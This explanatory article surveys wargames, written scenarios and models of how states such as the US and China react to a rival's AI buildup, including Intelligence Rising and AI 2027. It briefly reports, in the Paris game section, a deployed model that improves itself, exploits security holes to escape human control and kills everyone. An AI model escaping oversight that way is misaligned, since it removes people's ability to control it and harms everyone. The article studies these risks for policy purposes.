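# Wargames and scenarios of how rival states react to a visible AI buildup

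## What the exercises depict and how they are built

Researchers use wargames, written scenarios and simple mathematical models to study how a government might react when a rival builds up its artificial intelligence fast enough for outsiders to notice. The buildup consists of data centres, power plants and purchases of advanced chips, and the rivals are usually the United States and China. No government has yet faced a competitor plainly on course for AI that could change the balance of power, so researchers have very little history to consult and rely on these exercises instead.

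Outsiders already use satellite images to follow an AI data centre that Huawei runs near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. *Huawei Horinger*, a page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, lists the first building as operational in June 2025, partly because some of the cooling fans had left coloured smears on the image, a sign that they were turning. Cars parked outside helped to date another building. By August 2026 the campus held computing power equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly twice as much as in May.

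A national intelligence service presumably does better than this, but satellite images can't show what the chips are training or how capable the resulting model is. A government that sees the buildings go up still has to decide what to do.

### Four responses

A state that sees a rival building up its AI can try to catch up, negotiate limits, sabotage the rival's programme or openly attack it. A real government would probably mix these.

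In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, China tries to catch up with the United States. China is short of computing power, so its leaders send every new AI chip they can make or smuggle in to a single enormous site. *Plan A*, a later scenario from the same group, centers on negotiation. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task.

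*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is the usual reference on sabotage. It proposes that states deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to wreck the attempt, an arrangement it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as an analogue of nuclear mutual assured destruction. In one AI wargame, conventional missiles destroyed data centres and removed much of the world's stock of computing power. Policy analysts also want forcible options rehearsed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, recommends that American officials play through under what circumstances and by what means they might intervene to keep China from building artificial general intelligence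 (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

Sabotage differs from a strike mostly in its deniability. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), points out that a large missile attack would be obvious to everyone, while a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay covert. Covert attacks are harder to deter because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish an attacker it may never identify.

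Either kind of attack would normally be preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival that is not about to attack from becoming stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981 is a standard example. A pre-emptive attack is a first strike against a rival whose own attack looks imminent. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, applies the idea of preventive attack to AI. A great power that believes its rival is on the verge of superintelligence may fear economic, technological and military subjugation, and great powers facing such a threat have sometimes started preventive wars.

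### Why waiting looks dangerous

The case for acting early rests on compounding. Developers use AI to do AI research, so a better model helps them build the next one sooner. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its AI makes research go four times as fast as people could manage alone, which is the figure *AI 2027* gives for the first AI able to outdo the best human programmers. Six months later, the leader has done two years' worth of research and a follower without such help has done six months' worth, so the gap has grown from six months to two years. This calculation ignores theft and the long time it takes to manufacture chips, even with better software. Still, a follower that finds it roughly right will conclude that its options are shrinking and that it may no longer be able to respond by the time the danger is obvious.

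A first-mover advantage is any gain that goes to whoever reaches a capability first, whether it lasts for weeks or for good. It is easily confused with a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that one actor can impose its will on all the others, and the difference matters. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that players' views on first-mover advantage shaped how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

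Many people think this belief is wrong. They expect AI to spread much as electricity and computers did, and a lead to fade as others copy it. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the dispute, in which some expect rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and others expect catching up to become slower and more expensive. CNAS adds that a state with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks at a better price than the alternatives, and in some areas the conversion might not work.

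Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to outright dominance. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could never test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its behaviour or disconnect its systems from outside networks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), contains much the same argument, with the qualification that the difficulty holds "possibly even for an early ASI" (artificial superintelligence).

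These are good objections to decisive strategic advantage, but they are weaker against the smaller worry. An eighteen-month lead matters a great deal if the leader can do something irreversible in twelve months, but hardly at all if industry and armed forces need five years to absorb the technology. Judging how much a lead matters therefore requires knowing both how fast rivals copy, which nobody knows, and how fast research turns into usable power.

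The follower's chances also depend on the speed of the transition. IAPS judges that if AI develops into superintelligence over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch it off guard, though such a breakthrough would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

### Seeing the buildup and knowing the capability

Noticing an AI buildup can mean seeing its inputs or learning what the trained model can do. A state can see inputs such as buildings, power lines and chip shipments, but the model's capabilities leave no obvious trace outside the developer's servers.

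The input figures need care. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the "H100-equivalent", a unit Epoch AI also uses, as a chip's peak operations per second divided by the H100's. This measures the hardware's maximum capacity and does not show whether the owner is training a frontier model, answering customers' questions or leaving racks idle. Coverage is also incomplete. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's estimate that its public map covered about 15% of the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025.

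Better pictures would help only to a point, because a data centre that trains a medical model looks like one that trains a cyberweapon. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Kreps volume, contrast this with nuclear technology, whose infrastructure is observable and has a narrow range of uses. Civilian and military AI are closely integrated and often functionally identical, so inspectors could tell them apart only by gaining access to a state's military and economic secrets. Observers could also miss an advance, because a better training method might produce a large jump in capability without any new buildings.

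Governments therefore act on beliefs about capability, which may be badly wrong. Mueller's central point is that even if a disarming AI-enabled first strike is technically unrealistic, fear that a rival is close to one could still provoke a preventive attack. The state building up its AI can try to lower that risk by hardening or concealing its sites, threatening retaliation, or offering reassurance through transparency and shared technology. However, concealment leaves the rival with even less information.

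Sarah Kreps concludes that if the danger lies in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, a faster and more transparent race might be safer than a slow and murky one, because both sides would come to share an understanding of where the race stands. Miles Brundage objects that speed itself is dangerous, since competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's position seems stronger, at least for the kind of race most people expect. Kreps's argument requires openness as well as speed, and racing gives each side a reason to hide what it has.

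CNAS divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it, or both have it. It warns that these phases could blur together if AGI's emergence is neither discrete nor observable, and advises Washington to track performance thresholds as well as inputs.

### Exercises, scenarios and models

In a tabletop exercise, people play officials, governments or companies and decide how to respond to a developing situation, which the organisers present under set rules. RAND, the American research institute, runs a series called Day After AGI, in which participants advise the US president under a simulated National Security Advisor. In the Two Moonshots exercise, players first hear that China has launched a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. They then receive an inject, which is new information that forces a decision. In this case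 it is a request for government support from an American company that claims to have already reached AGI.

The value of these wargames lies largely in the players' arguments. *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, says that how and why players decide matters as well as what they decide, and it treats the debrief as essential. Making choices that have consequences inside the game arguably brings people closer to real conditions than answering a survey would. War on the Rocks also notes that wargames are usually run only a few times, with uncontrolled variables, and that players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure. If four groups out of six choose restraint, that does not show that a real government would do so two times in three.

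Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six each, and said the aim was preparedness rather than prediction. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot test a scenario's premise. Players of Two Moonshots learn of China's programme from an intelligence report that the organisers wrote, so the exercise cannot show whether real agencies would have discovered it. All the players are on the American side, so no opposing team responds to their moves, as one can in wargames with rival teams such as Intelligence Rising.

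A scenario is a written account of one possible course of events, in which the authors decide what every party does. Writing one can reveal whether a plan is coherent. The AI Futures Project believes that most AI policy proposals fail what it calls scenario scrutiny, meaning that gaps appear when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal works. But a scenario cannot test whether a rival state would go along with the plan, because the authors choose the rival's response. *Plan A* has Washington and Beijing sign a deal in 2029, but it presents the deal as a recommendation and only its consequences as predictions, so the signing is not evidence that the two governments would agree to it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the whole plan a wish list.

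Some groups write several scenarios to avoid relying on one. RAND examined eight long-run geopolitical outcomes of AGI development, varying how centralised that development is. A workshop of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concluded in *AI National Security Scenarios* that governments must prepare for a full range of futures.

In a mathematical model nobody chooses at all, in the ordinary sense. The authors assign payoffs, and the choice follows by calculation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Whoever reaches AGI first gets *A*, the other gets *B*, and both pay a shared cost *c* if either accelerates. A country that stays at baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*,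 below one half, of arriving first. Acceleration is then the better choice whatever the rival does, provided that

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

With invented values of 100 for *A*, 40 for *B* and 0.2 for *x*, the left side is 18. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate, even though both would be better off holding back. If it is 25, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, so each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

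The calculation shows exactly which assumption the conclusion depends on, which players' remarks seldom do, but it cannot show that the assumption is true. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough advantage for the second mover would change the result. The countries in their model can only choose a speed, not sabotage or strike. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* adds pre-emptive strikes to a similar model and finds that they make the rivalry less stable, while cumulative risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation.

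The table lists the main cases. Runs apply only to exercises that people play.

| Case | Organiser and date | Format | Runs | Who observes whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Technology Strategy Roleplay; study published 2025 | Wargame with rival teams | 43 | States and companies watch one another |
| *AI 2027* | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | Scenario with two endings | None | China watches, and steals from, the leading US project |
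| AI Futures Project exercises | AI Futures Project, ongoing | Wargame | About 25 before *AI 2027*, more since | Governments, companies and AI systems watch one another |
| Two Moonshots | RAND; Predd and colleagues, 2025 | Tabletop exercise, US side only | 6 | US officials assess a Chinese programme and a US company |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025 | Deterrence proposal | None | Rival powers watch each other's AI projects |
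| *A Prisoner's Dilemma* | RAND; Abraham and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematical model | None | In the one-round version, neither country sees the other's choice |
| *Plan A* | AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Scenario | None | The US, China and others see each other's research under a deal |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | CNAS, August 2026 | Analysis in four phases | None | The US and China gauge each other's progress |
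| Eight AGI futures | RAND, 2025 | Scenario set | None | No fixed observer; compares outcomes for the US |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* | Centre for International Governance Innovation | Workshop on scenarios | One workshop | No fixed pair of rivals |

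## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. People play both the American and Chinese sides, so a team that cuts off its rival's chips soon sees how the rival responds. The three researchers who ran the game from 2020 to 2024 published their lessons from 43 sessions. Running the game left them more worried about a war over AI.

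The game goes back to 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) visited the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's page on the game's history, *Intelligence Rising*. From 2018, Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher developed the idea into a free-form game in which players could choose their roles and attempt almost anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants. In one, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 their world had 17.1% unemployment, a universal basic income, Chinese preparations for a small city on Mars, and an AGI that sources were between 25% and 75% confident was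 safe.

Patterns are hard to find in games like that because the roles and rules change every time. In 2019 a group met in Oxford for five days and built a version with fixed teams and a fixed map of possible technologies. The game moved online because of the pandemic, and in-person play resumed in 2022.

### One turn of the game

Most games have four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). In the 2019 version, two people played each team, for example a president and a defence secretary, or a chief executive and the head of the company's AI lab. The four teams leave out Europe, Taiwan and nearly everyone else. The designers had tried other actors in the free-form years and found that those who neither built advanced AI nor directly governed its builders had few moves and rarely changed the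 ending.

Each team has a budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military) and cyber power. It also has an AI research capacity, a single number that combines researchers, data and compute. The teams share a global stability score, which starts at seven out of ten.

A turn normally stands for two years and opens with negotiation. Each team then commits to two policy actions and decides how to use its research capacity, without knowing what the others have chosen. A policy action can be almost anything, such as an export ban, a treaty, a bribe or a naval blockade. A US team that uses both actions on winning the next election has none left for AI that turn. Teams can keep their actions and research secret from everyone but the facilitator, though a rival's spies may find out.

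Research follows a "technology tree", which sets out which advances a team needs before it can try for the next. The version used in the 43 games has two branches with several levels each, one for language and modelling the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. In the 2019 rules, research success depended on dice rolls, with one die for every unit of talent on the project, so a team with more talent had more chances to succeed.

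The facilitator resolves all actions at once. In an invented turn, the US team announces a ban on chip exports and secretly tries to hack Tencent, while Tencent secretly puts its whole capacity into the next level of the tree. The facilitator announces the ban, decides how much it hurts Chinese research and probably lowers global stability. In private, the facilitator compares the two sides' cyber power, rolls dice and tells the Americans whether they have found Tencent's project. Players then start the next two years with slightly different information.

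Some moves have their own tests. If the US team tries to nationalise an AI company, it may have to pass a roll that represents opposition in Congress, or beat the company in a contest of soft power that represents a court case. New AI products create "concerns", harmful side effects that lower stability unless someone spends an action on them. Every second turn includes a US presidential election, which the facilitator decides with a die roll that accounts for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

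Play typically continues until a team builds "radically transformative AI". CSER defines this as AI that could bring practically irreversible change across most important parts of life, extreme enough to radically change the usual measures of human progress or reverse trends that looked permanent. Farming and the steam engine are the historical comparisons, while electricity falls in the lower category of "transformative". In the game, two systems at the fourth and highest level of the tree qualify: an AGI that pursues its own goals, and "comprehensive AI services", a broad set of AI systems that do the work without a single agent in charge.

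A team that deploys such a system has to roll for whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy one on the last turn, each rolls separately, and one failure is enough to cause a bad ending. If every system had a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), two would both be safe 49% of the time, and three would all be safe 34% of the time. A close finish is therefore more dangerous than a win by one team far ahead of the rest, even if no fighting breaks out.

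### What the facilitators studied

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. One or more of Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran each game. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and led the process of drawing out what the other three had learned.

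The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, describing the main events and rating eleven themes such as espionage and military threats. They did so for 17 of the 43 games. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator had also written a report for the client. Saeri gave each of the three facilitators a refresher made from their own forms. Each then separately listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know, what keeps happening in the games, and how running them had changed their own views. Finally, the three worked with Saeri to put their answers on virtual sticky notes and sort them into clusters.

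A typical game had 8 to 12 players. Five much larger games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Most of the others were for universities, training courses, student groups, think tanks and charities, but four were for AI companies and two for insurers. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

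### Racing for talent and chips

When all research is public, the companies almost always end up racing. They poach one another's researchers and put most of their capacity into whatever unlocks the next level. They also spend a lot of time telling both governments how important AI safety is. Near the finish, they either ignore safety until the very end or try to get a government to pay for it, and then rush to find the safety research they skipped.

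In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy whether it would rather wait. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. This is the most striking result in the study, since many of the players already cared about AI safety. Some games went better because players agreed to pause earlier, before any team had reached the top of the technology tree. Stopping seems to be possible while the most advanced AI is still a few years away, and much harder once a team has it.

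Governments rarely stay out of the race. In most games they back their own companies with money, contracts or partnerships, so that the companies race on their behalf. In a large minority the two states race directly, which usually requires them to first take over the companies that know how to build the technology. The Chinese government and its company tend to merge in practice almost from the start. Although the facilitators introduce them as separate teams and nobody tells them to merge, they often spend most of the game at the same table. American companies need more persuading, usually through favourable regulation, and more often act without their government's knowledge.

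All the teams hoard the resources needed to build AI. American teams hand out visas to AI researchers, Alphabet opens laboratories in Europe and Africa, Tencent recruits through its video games, and China builds up its own chip industry. Early versions of the game treated talent as the scarce input. In most of the later games, teams fought mainly over compute, and the designers added a mechanism to track it separately after a participant asked for one.

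Taiwan enters the games because TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American companies use there. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against the island mainly because of compute, and Chinese forces ended up seizing TSMC's factories. The seizure sets the American teams back a long way, and it can help China if its engineers get the factories running again. In other games China blockades the island or stops its chip exports, the United States retaliates, and global stability falls even if the fighting goes no further.

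But losing Taiwan does not usually decide the game. The facilitators generally found that disruptions to the chip supply slow AI down without stopping it, and leave the two sides trusting each other less. The effect is limited partly because the games assumed new American factories would be producing chips by 2026 or 2027, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that later dates would make the loss of Taiwan worse. The general result still makes sense, because the chips already in data centres keep working, and a team that expects no more of them may decide to use what it has as quickly as possible.

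Theft matters at least as much as supply. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common actions players took. One side often leads in research while the other leads in cyber power, so the side behind in research can catch up in a single move. Some teams played well for hours, then learned in the last turn that someone had stolen their work. Even when companies and governments pooled their defences, the attacker sometimes succeeded on a lucky dice roll.

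The facilitators also noticed that a buildup of cyber power tends to be more destabilising than a military one. They suggest this is because teams can build cyber power in secret, unlike armies, and because players see hacking as a smaller breach of the rules than shooting. In these games at least, players coped better with the threat they could see, which is in some tension with the idea that a visible buildup is what alarms a rival.

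### Why deals come late and break

Few games produce an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one does, the facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply or cheat. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification. Usually at least one team cheats, and it has enough research capacity for the cheating to matter.

More often the two governments start talking only when somebody is about to win. By then they have a few minutes to agree on who will control the AI, and they generally fail. Hastily drafted deals have broken down into cyberattacks or open fighting in the final minutes of the game. The best endings came from teams that saw the danger early, built trust over several turns and wrote a treaty with strict verification, though even these teams typically had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

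Avin and colleagues had seen something similar in the first structured games. Players found it easier to cooperate if they started early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous system nearing completion or a serious accident. They sometimes forgave past spying and sabotage in order to cooperate, so early hostility does not rule out a deal. But the common threat tends to become obvious when the leader has most to gain by carrying on.

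American elections make this harder. US teams spend many of their actions on getting re-elected, and the facilitators found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president was usually very disruptive, because the new president dropped agreements the old one had made. Chinese teams were steadier and put more into safety. Neither point deserves much weight. Most players came from Europe and North America, so the Chinese teams' behavior reflects how a mostly Western group imagines China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that players who are confident in a role may still portray it inaccurately, and even American citizens had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

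### Why the runner-up attacks

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place, usually a government with its company, attacks the leader to stop it from reaching radically transformative AI. The facilitators call this pattern "bad losers". Either side can be the attacker. In a typical example, China learns from published research or its own spies that Alphabet is close. China and Tencent then launch a joint cyber operation to halt the project or, failing that, to steal the result. If cyber power isn't enough, players can also use hard power to slow the leader down, and in a few games they used nuclear weapons.

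Players attack because they believe that radically transformative AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody has promised them that they will keep their independence afterwards. The rival's deployment therefore looks like the end of that independence, and even an attack that will probably fail can seem better than doing nothing. The trailing team attacks late because it can hope to catch up until then, and because it becomes clear only near the end that the rival is about to deploy.

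Making the AI safe does not remove this motive. The facilitators say they have often seen strong safety efforts undone because a state that was behind started a conflict to stop its rival from permanently imposing its values on the world. Beijing would still have reason to fear an American superintelligence that perfectly obeyed Washington. The Chinese team also sometimes responds with a physical attack when two American companies race each other and neglect safety, because it doubts that either company can control what it is building.

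War did not improve the ending of any game. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers and safety work, and gave the surviving projects a reason to rush deployment before the next attack. A strike meant to stop a dangerous system can therefore make the remaining ones more dangerous, and a government considering sabotage might easily overlook this risk.

The facilitators had expected races to be risky, but they grew more concerned about direct military conflict after repeatedly watching runners-up feel justified in attacking once deployment looked imminent. They have also become more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. This is a considerable concession from researchers who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values. They reason that losing the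 race while keeping your own government is far better than a global catastrophe.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose a treaty, signed before anyone wins the race, that guarantees both democratic and non-democratic states their independence afterwards. It would have to address the runner-up's fear directly, by reducing what it stands to lose by waiting. But the winner could ignore the treaty. China, for example, could promise to let Western states build their own advanced AI, then break that promise if it got there first. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest building the commitment into the AI systems themselves and having each side inspect the other's development to verify this. They admit that this would take unprecedented cooperation on secret technology. Existing disputes would also get in the way, since China would probably not want to sign a guarantee of sovereignty that covered Taiwan.

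The explanation of the problem is more convincing than the proposed solution. A promise that matters only after one party has become vastly stronger is about the hardest kind to enforce, and a trailing government would know that.

### A chip ban in Paris

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, published in August 2025, describes one game in Paris. The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers, and Gruetzemacher moderated.

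About an hour into the game, when its calendar had reached 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China to hold back Chinese AI. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Presumably, China has a reason to leave Taiwan's chip factories alone as long as it can buy their chips, even through middlemen. After the ban, China loses less if a war destroys the factories and gains more if it captures them intact. The American lead that the ban was meant to preserve also depends on Taiwan.

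In this case, though, the moderator made the link between the ban and the invasion, and TIME reports no Chinese attack on the island. The episode is better evidence of how someone who has run many such games thinks an export ban would affect the risk than of what the Chinese team would have done.

The game ended in human extinction instead. Research breakthroughs put human-level AI within reach by 2027, and in that turn no team spent anything on safety research. Gruetzemacher warned the teams that catastrophe was only a matter of time if they continued this way, but they distrusted each other and carried on. Later in 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security holes that let it escape human control, and killed everyone with nanotechnology.

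The Paris game is not one of the 43. The study's list stops in July 2024, and its only French entry is a session that Avin ran for an insurance company in December 2020. Each turn in Paris also seems to have covered more than the standard two years, so the rules may have differed, but the game ended much as the study would lead one to expect.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* summarises the facilitators' findings without describing a particular game. It reports that a session takes four to five hours and quotes Gruetzemacher as saying that races are "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". Because it draws on the same evidence, it should not count as separate confirmation.

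Governments have run similar exercises in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room, tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, and played them against each other. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

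### How far to trust the findings

The study had forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so most of its evidence is what three people remembered, sometimes years later. They report it in phrases such as "quite a few games" because they did not code each game against a fixed list and count the results. An attack on the leader in the last ten minutes is also easier to remember than an uneventful game.

The same three people designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper. They also compared notes for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge all this, and add that they are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation.

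Then there are the rules, which favour some outcomes over others.

| What happens | How often | What in the game encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race when research is public | Almost always | Teams have victory conditions, and research capacity buys progress |
| Governments react too slowly | Most games | By design, companies run ahead unless governments act early |
| China seizes Taiwan's chip factories for compute | About a third of the more recent games | Compute feeds directly into research capacity |
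| A party cheats on a deal to slow or share development | Usually, in the few games with a deal | The facilitator privately offers each party the chance |
| The runner-up attacks | "Quite a few" games | The game is implicitly zero-sum and ends soon afterwards |
| A team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | Never | Nothing, as the facilitator offers the delay openly |

The designers made AI advance faster than they expected in reality, partly to unsettle players and partly to keep the politics familiar. Real progress up to 2024 was closer to the game than to their expectations. The choice to give the leading roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft has held up less well, because start-ups have produced much of the best work, as the facilitators admit. In the free-form version, players were told that about one in ten of their actions should be something they thought only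 10% likely. That is a good way to explore surprises, but it limits what the games can show about how often governments would really do such things.

The game's ending probably matters most for the attacks. A team that bombs a data centre on the last turn avoids the retaliation, sanctions and deaths that a real government would face. People tend to take more risks when they won't face the consequences, and this game stops at about the moment when an attack is most tempting. A version that continued for two or three turns after the first deployment would be a fairer test.

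The players knew and worried about AI risk, so they should have been more willing than most people to delay an unsafe system. That none did is fairly strong evidence of how hard it is to stop at the end of a race. But they were also unusually ready to believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will control the future, and that belief is what drives the runner-up to attack. Officials who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, might do very little when a rival pulls ahead. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House until August 2025, told TIME that most people in the administration thought talk of an intelligence explosion was overblown.

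So we can't infer from the games how likely a trailing government is to use force. They do show that intelligent people, many of them well informed about AI, can talk themselves into it within an afternoon. Players did so because they believed that winning the race would be decisive, that their rival was about to win, and that the loser would have no protection. A government trying to tell whether its rival was moving towards an attack could watch for those beliefs as well as for troop movements. Most of the players were British or American, so the games can't settle whether Chinese officials would reason the same way. The facilitators would like other teams to build and run such games in other parts of the world.

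## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts two governments in much the same position as the players of Intelligence Rising, but they stay in it for more than a year, and neither openly attacks the other. The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that hands its AI research over to AI during 2027, and China's attempts to keep up.

The five authors wrote the scenario's first period, asked what would happen next, and carried on until they reached an ending. They then threw the draft away and started again many times. They also drew on their tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Lifland, one of the five, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group knew of no good scenarios that tried to play events all the way through.

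AI 2027 has two endings. In the one its writers found most plausible, America races on. They wrote the other, in which America slows down, to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. Because they chose that outcome in advance, the second ending is weaker evidence of what they expect.

AI 2027 uses the term "AI R&D progress multiplier" for how much AI speeds up research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier leaves out gains from adding more chips, which account for roughly half of AI progress.

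### China pools its chips and steals a model

In AI 2027, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power by mid-2026, equal to 3 million H100 chips and double its total a year earlier. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that of the 1.5 million H100 equivalents added that year, about 800,000 come from Huawei's chips, 450,000 (30%) from smuggled Nvidia chips, and 250,000 from legal imports. American export controls therefore limit China's computing power but don't stop it from growing.

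China's leader has long distrusted software companies, but he commits to the AI race. He begins to nationalise AI research, and Chinese companies start sharing ideas, and later models, in a group led by the fictional DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to one enormous site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. DeepCent's group uses almost half of China's AI compute. Most of the rest runs services such as social media recommendations, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be much use.

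Concentrating computing power in one place lets DeepCent train larger models and makes the project easier to guard. It also creates a single point of failure, which matters once the United States starts considering missile strikes.

In the scenario, some Chinese Communist Party members already want to blockade or invade Taiwan. The leadership prefers to steal OpenBrain's model weights, but has to decide when. Its hackers think they can do this only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. If they act in 2026, they get Agent-1, which speeds up algorithmic progress by about 50%. If they wait, they might get a far better model, or find that they can no longer get in.

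In AI 2027, China waits for a more capable model before stealing one from OpenBrain, a fictional US AI company. In February 2027 it steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails because it placed its spies too late. Shortly before the theft, the US President considers a memo whose options range from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain, and settles for adding security requirements to a defence contract.

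After the theft, the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. By now the Tianwan site holds 40% of China's AI compute, and its operators have closed its outside connections and separated its internal systems. The attacks do no serious immediate damage, mainly because China started hardening the site before giving America a reason to attack. Both countries then move military forces around Taiwan to show they are serious.

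The American side is still ahead after the theft. OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's computing power, so it can run far more copies of the same model, and the other American companies together have five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

### The arithmetic of August 2027

By August, AI plainly does most of the research, and the mood in the White House is like that of the worst part of the Cold War. Officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless in a cyberwar.

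OpenBrain's multiplier is 25 and DeepCent's is 10. In one month, OpenBrain makes 25 months of algorithmic progress at the human pace and DeepCent makes 10, so each month widens the gap by

25 − 10 = 15 months.

After three months at those speeds, DeepCent would have fallen another 45 months behind in algorithmic progress. The overall gap grows more slowly, because faster research doesn't speed up chip production. If algorithms provide half of AI progress and both sides add chips at the usual rate, the overall gap grows by about 7.5 months each month.

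DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain, but OpenBrain's research speed multiplier rises from 10 in June to 50 by September. At that speed, OpenBrain does 100 months of human-paced research, more than eight years' worth, in two months. The calendar lag changes little, from two months in October to three in November in the race ending, but the amount of research it represents grows several times over.

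In AI 2027, China is behind and becomes desperate because new American export restrictions will worsen DeepCent's chip shortage. Every option Beijing has, including an offer to negotiate, therefore loses value with each month it waits.

However, the calculation assumes that there is always more progress to make. If there are limits, a lab with a higher multiplier reaches them sooner. Suppose the improvements still available amount to five years of human research. OpenBrain would use them up in 2.4 months. DeepCent would need six months, plus the time to make up its existing deficit, but it would narrow OpenBrain's lead because OpenBrain could no longer improve. China's position would therefore improve if it survived several dangerous months. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that such limits exist, but in their scenario OpenBrain's AI designs a new kind of successor soon after the old design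 nears its limits, so DeepCent never gets the chance to catch up.

US officials consider using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to take data centres from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. They also ask the Pentagon to plan military strikes on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Diplomats study an arms control treaty, but most officials would rather extend the American lead.

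In Beijing, the doves want to try another theft, perhaps by getting people inside a data centre. The hawks want to act against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. China also approaches American diplomats about arms control, without success.

| Date | Computing power | What the governments do |
|---|---|---|
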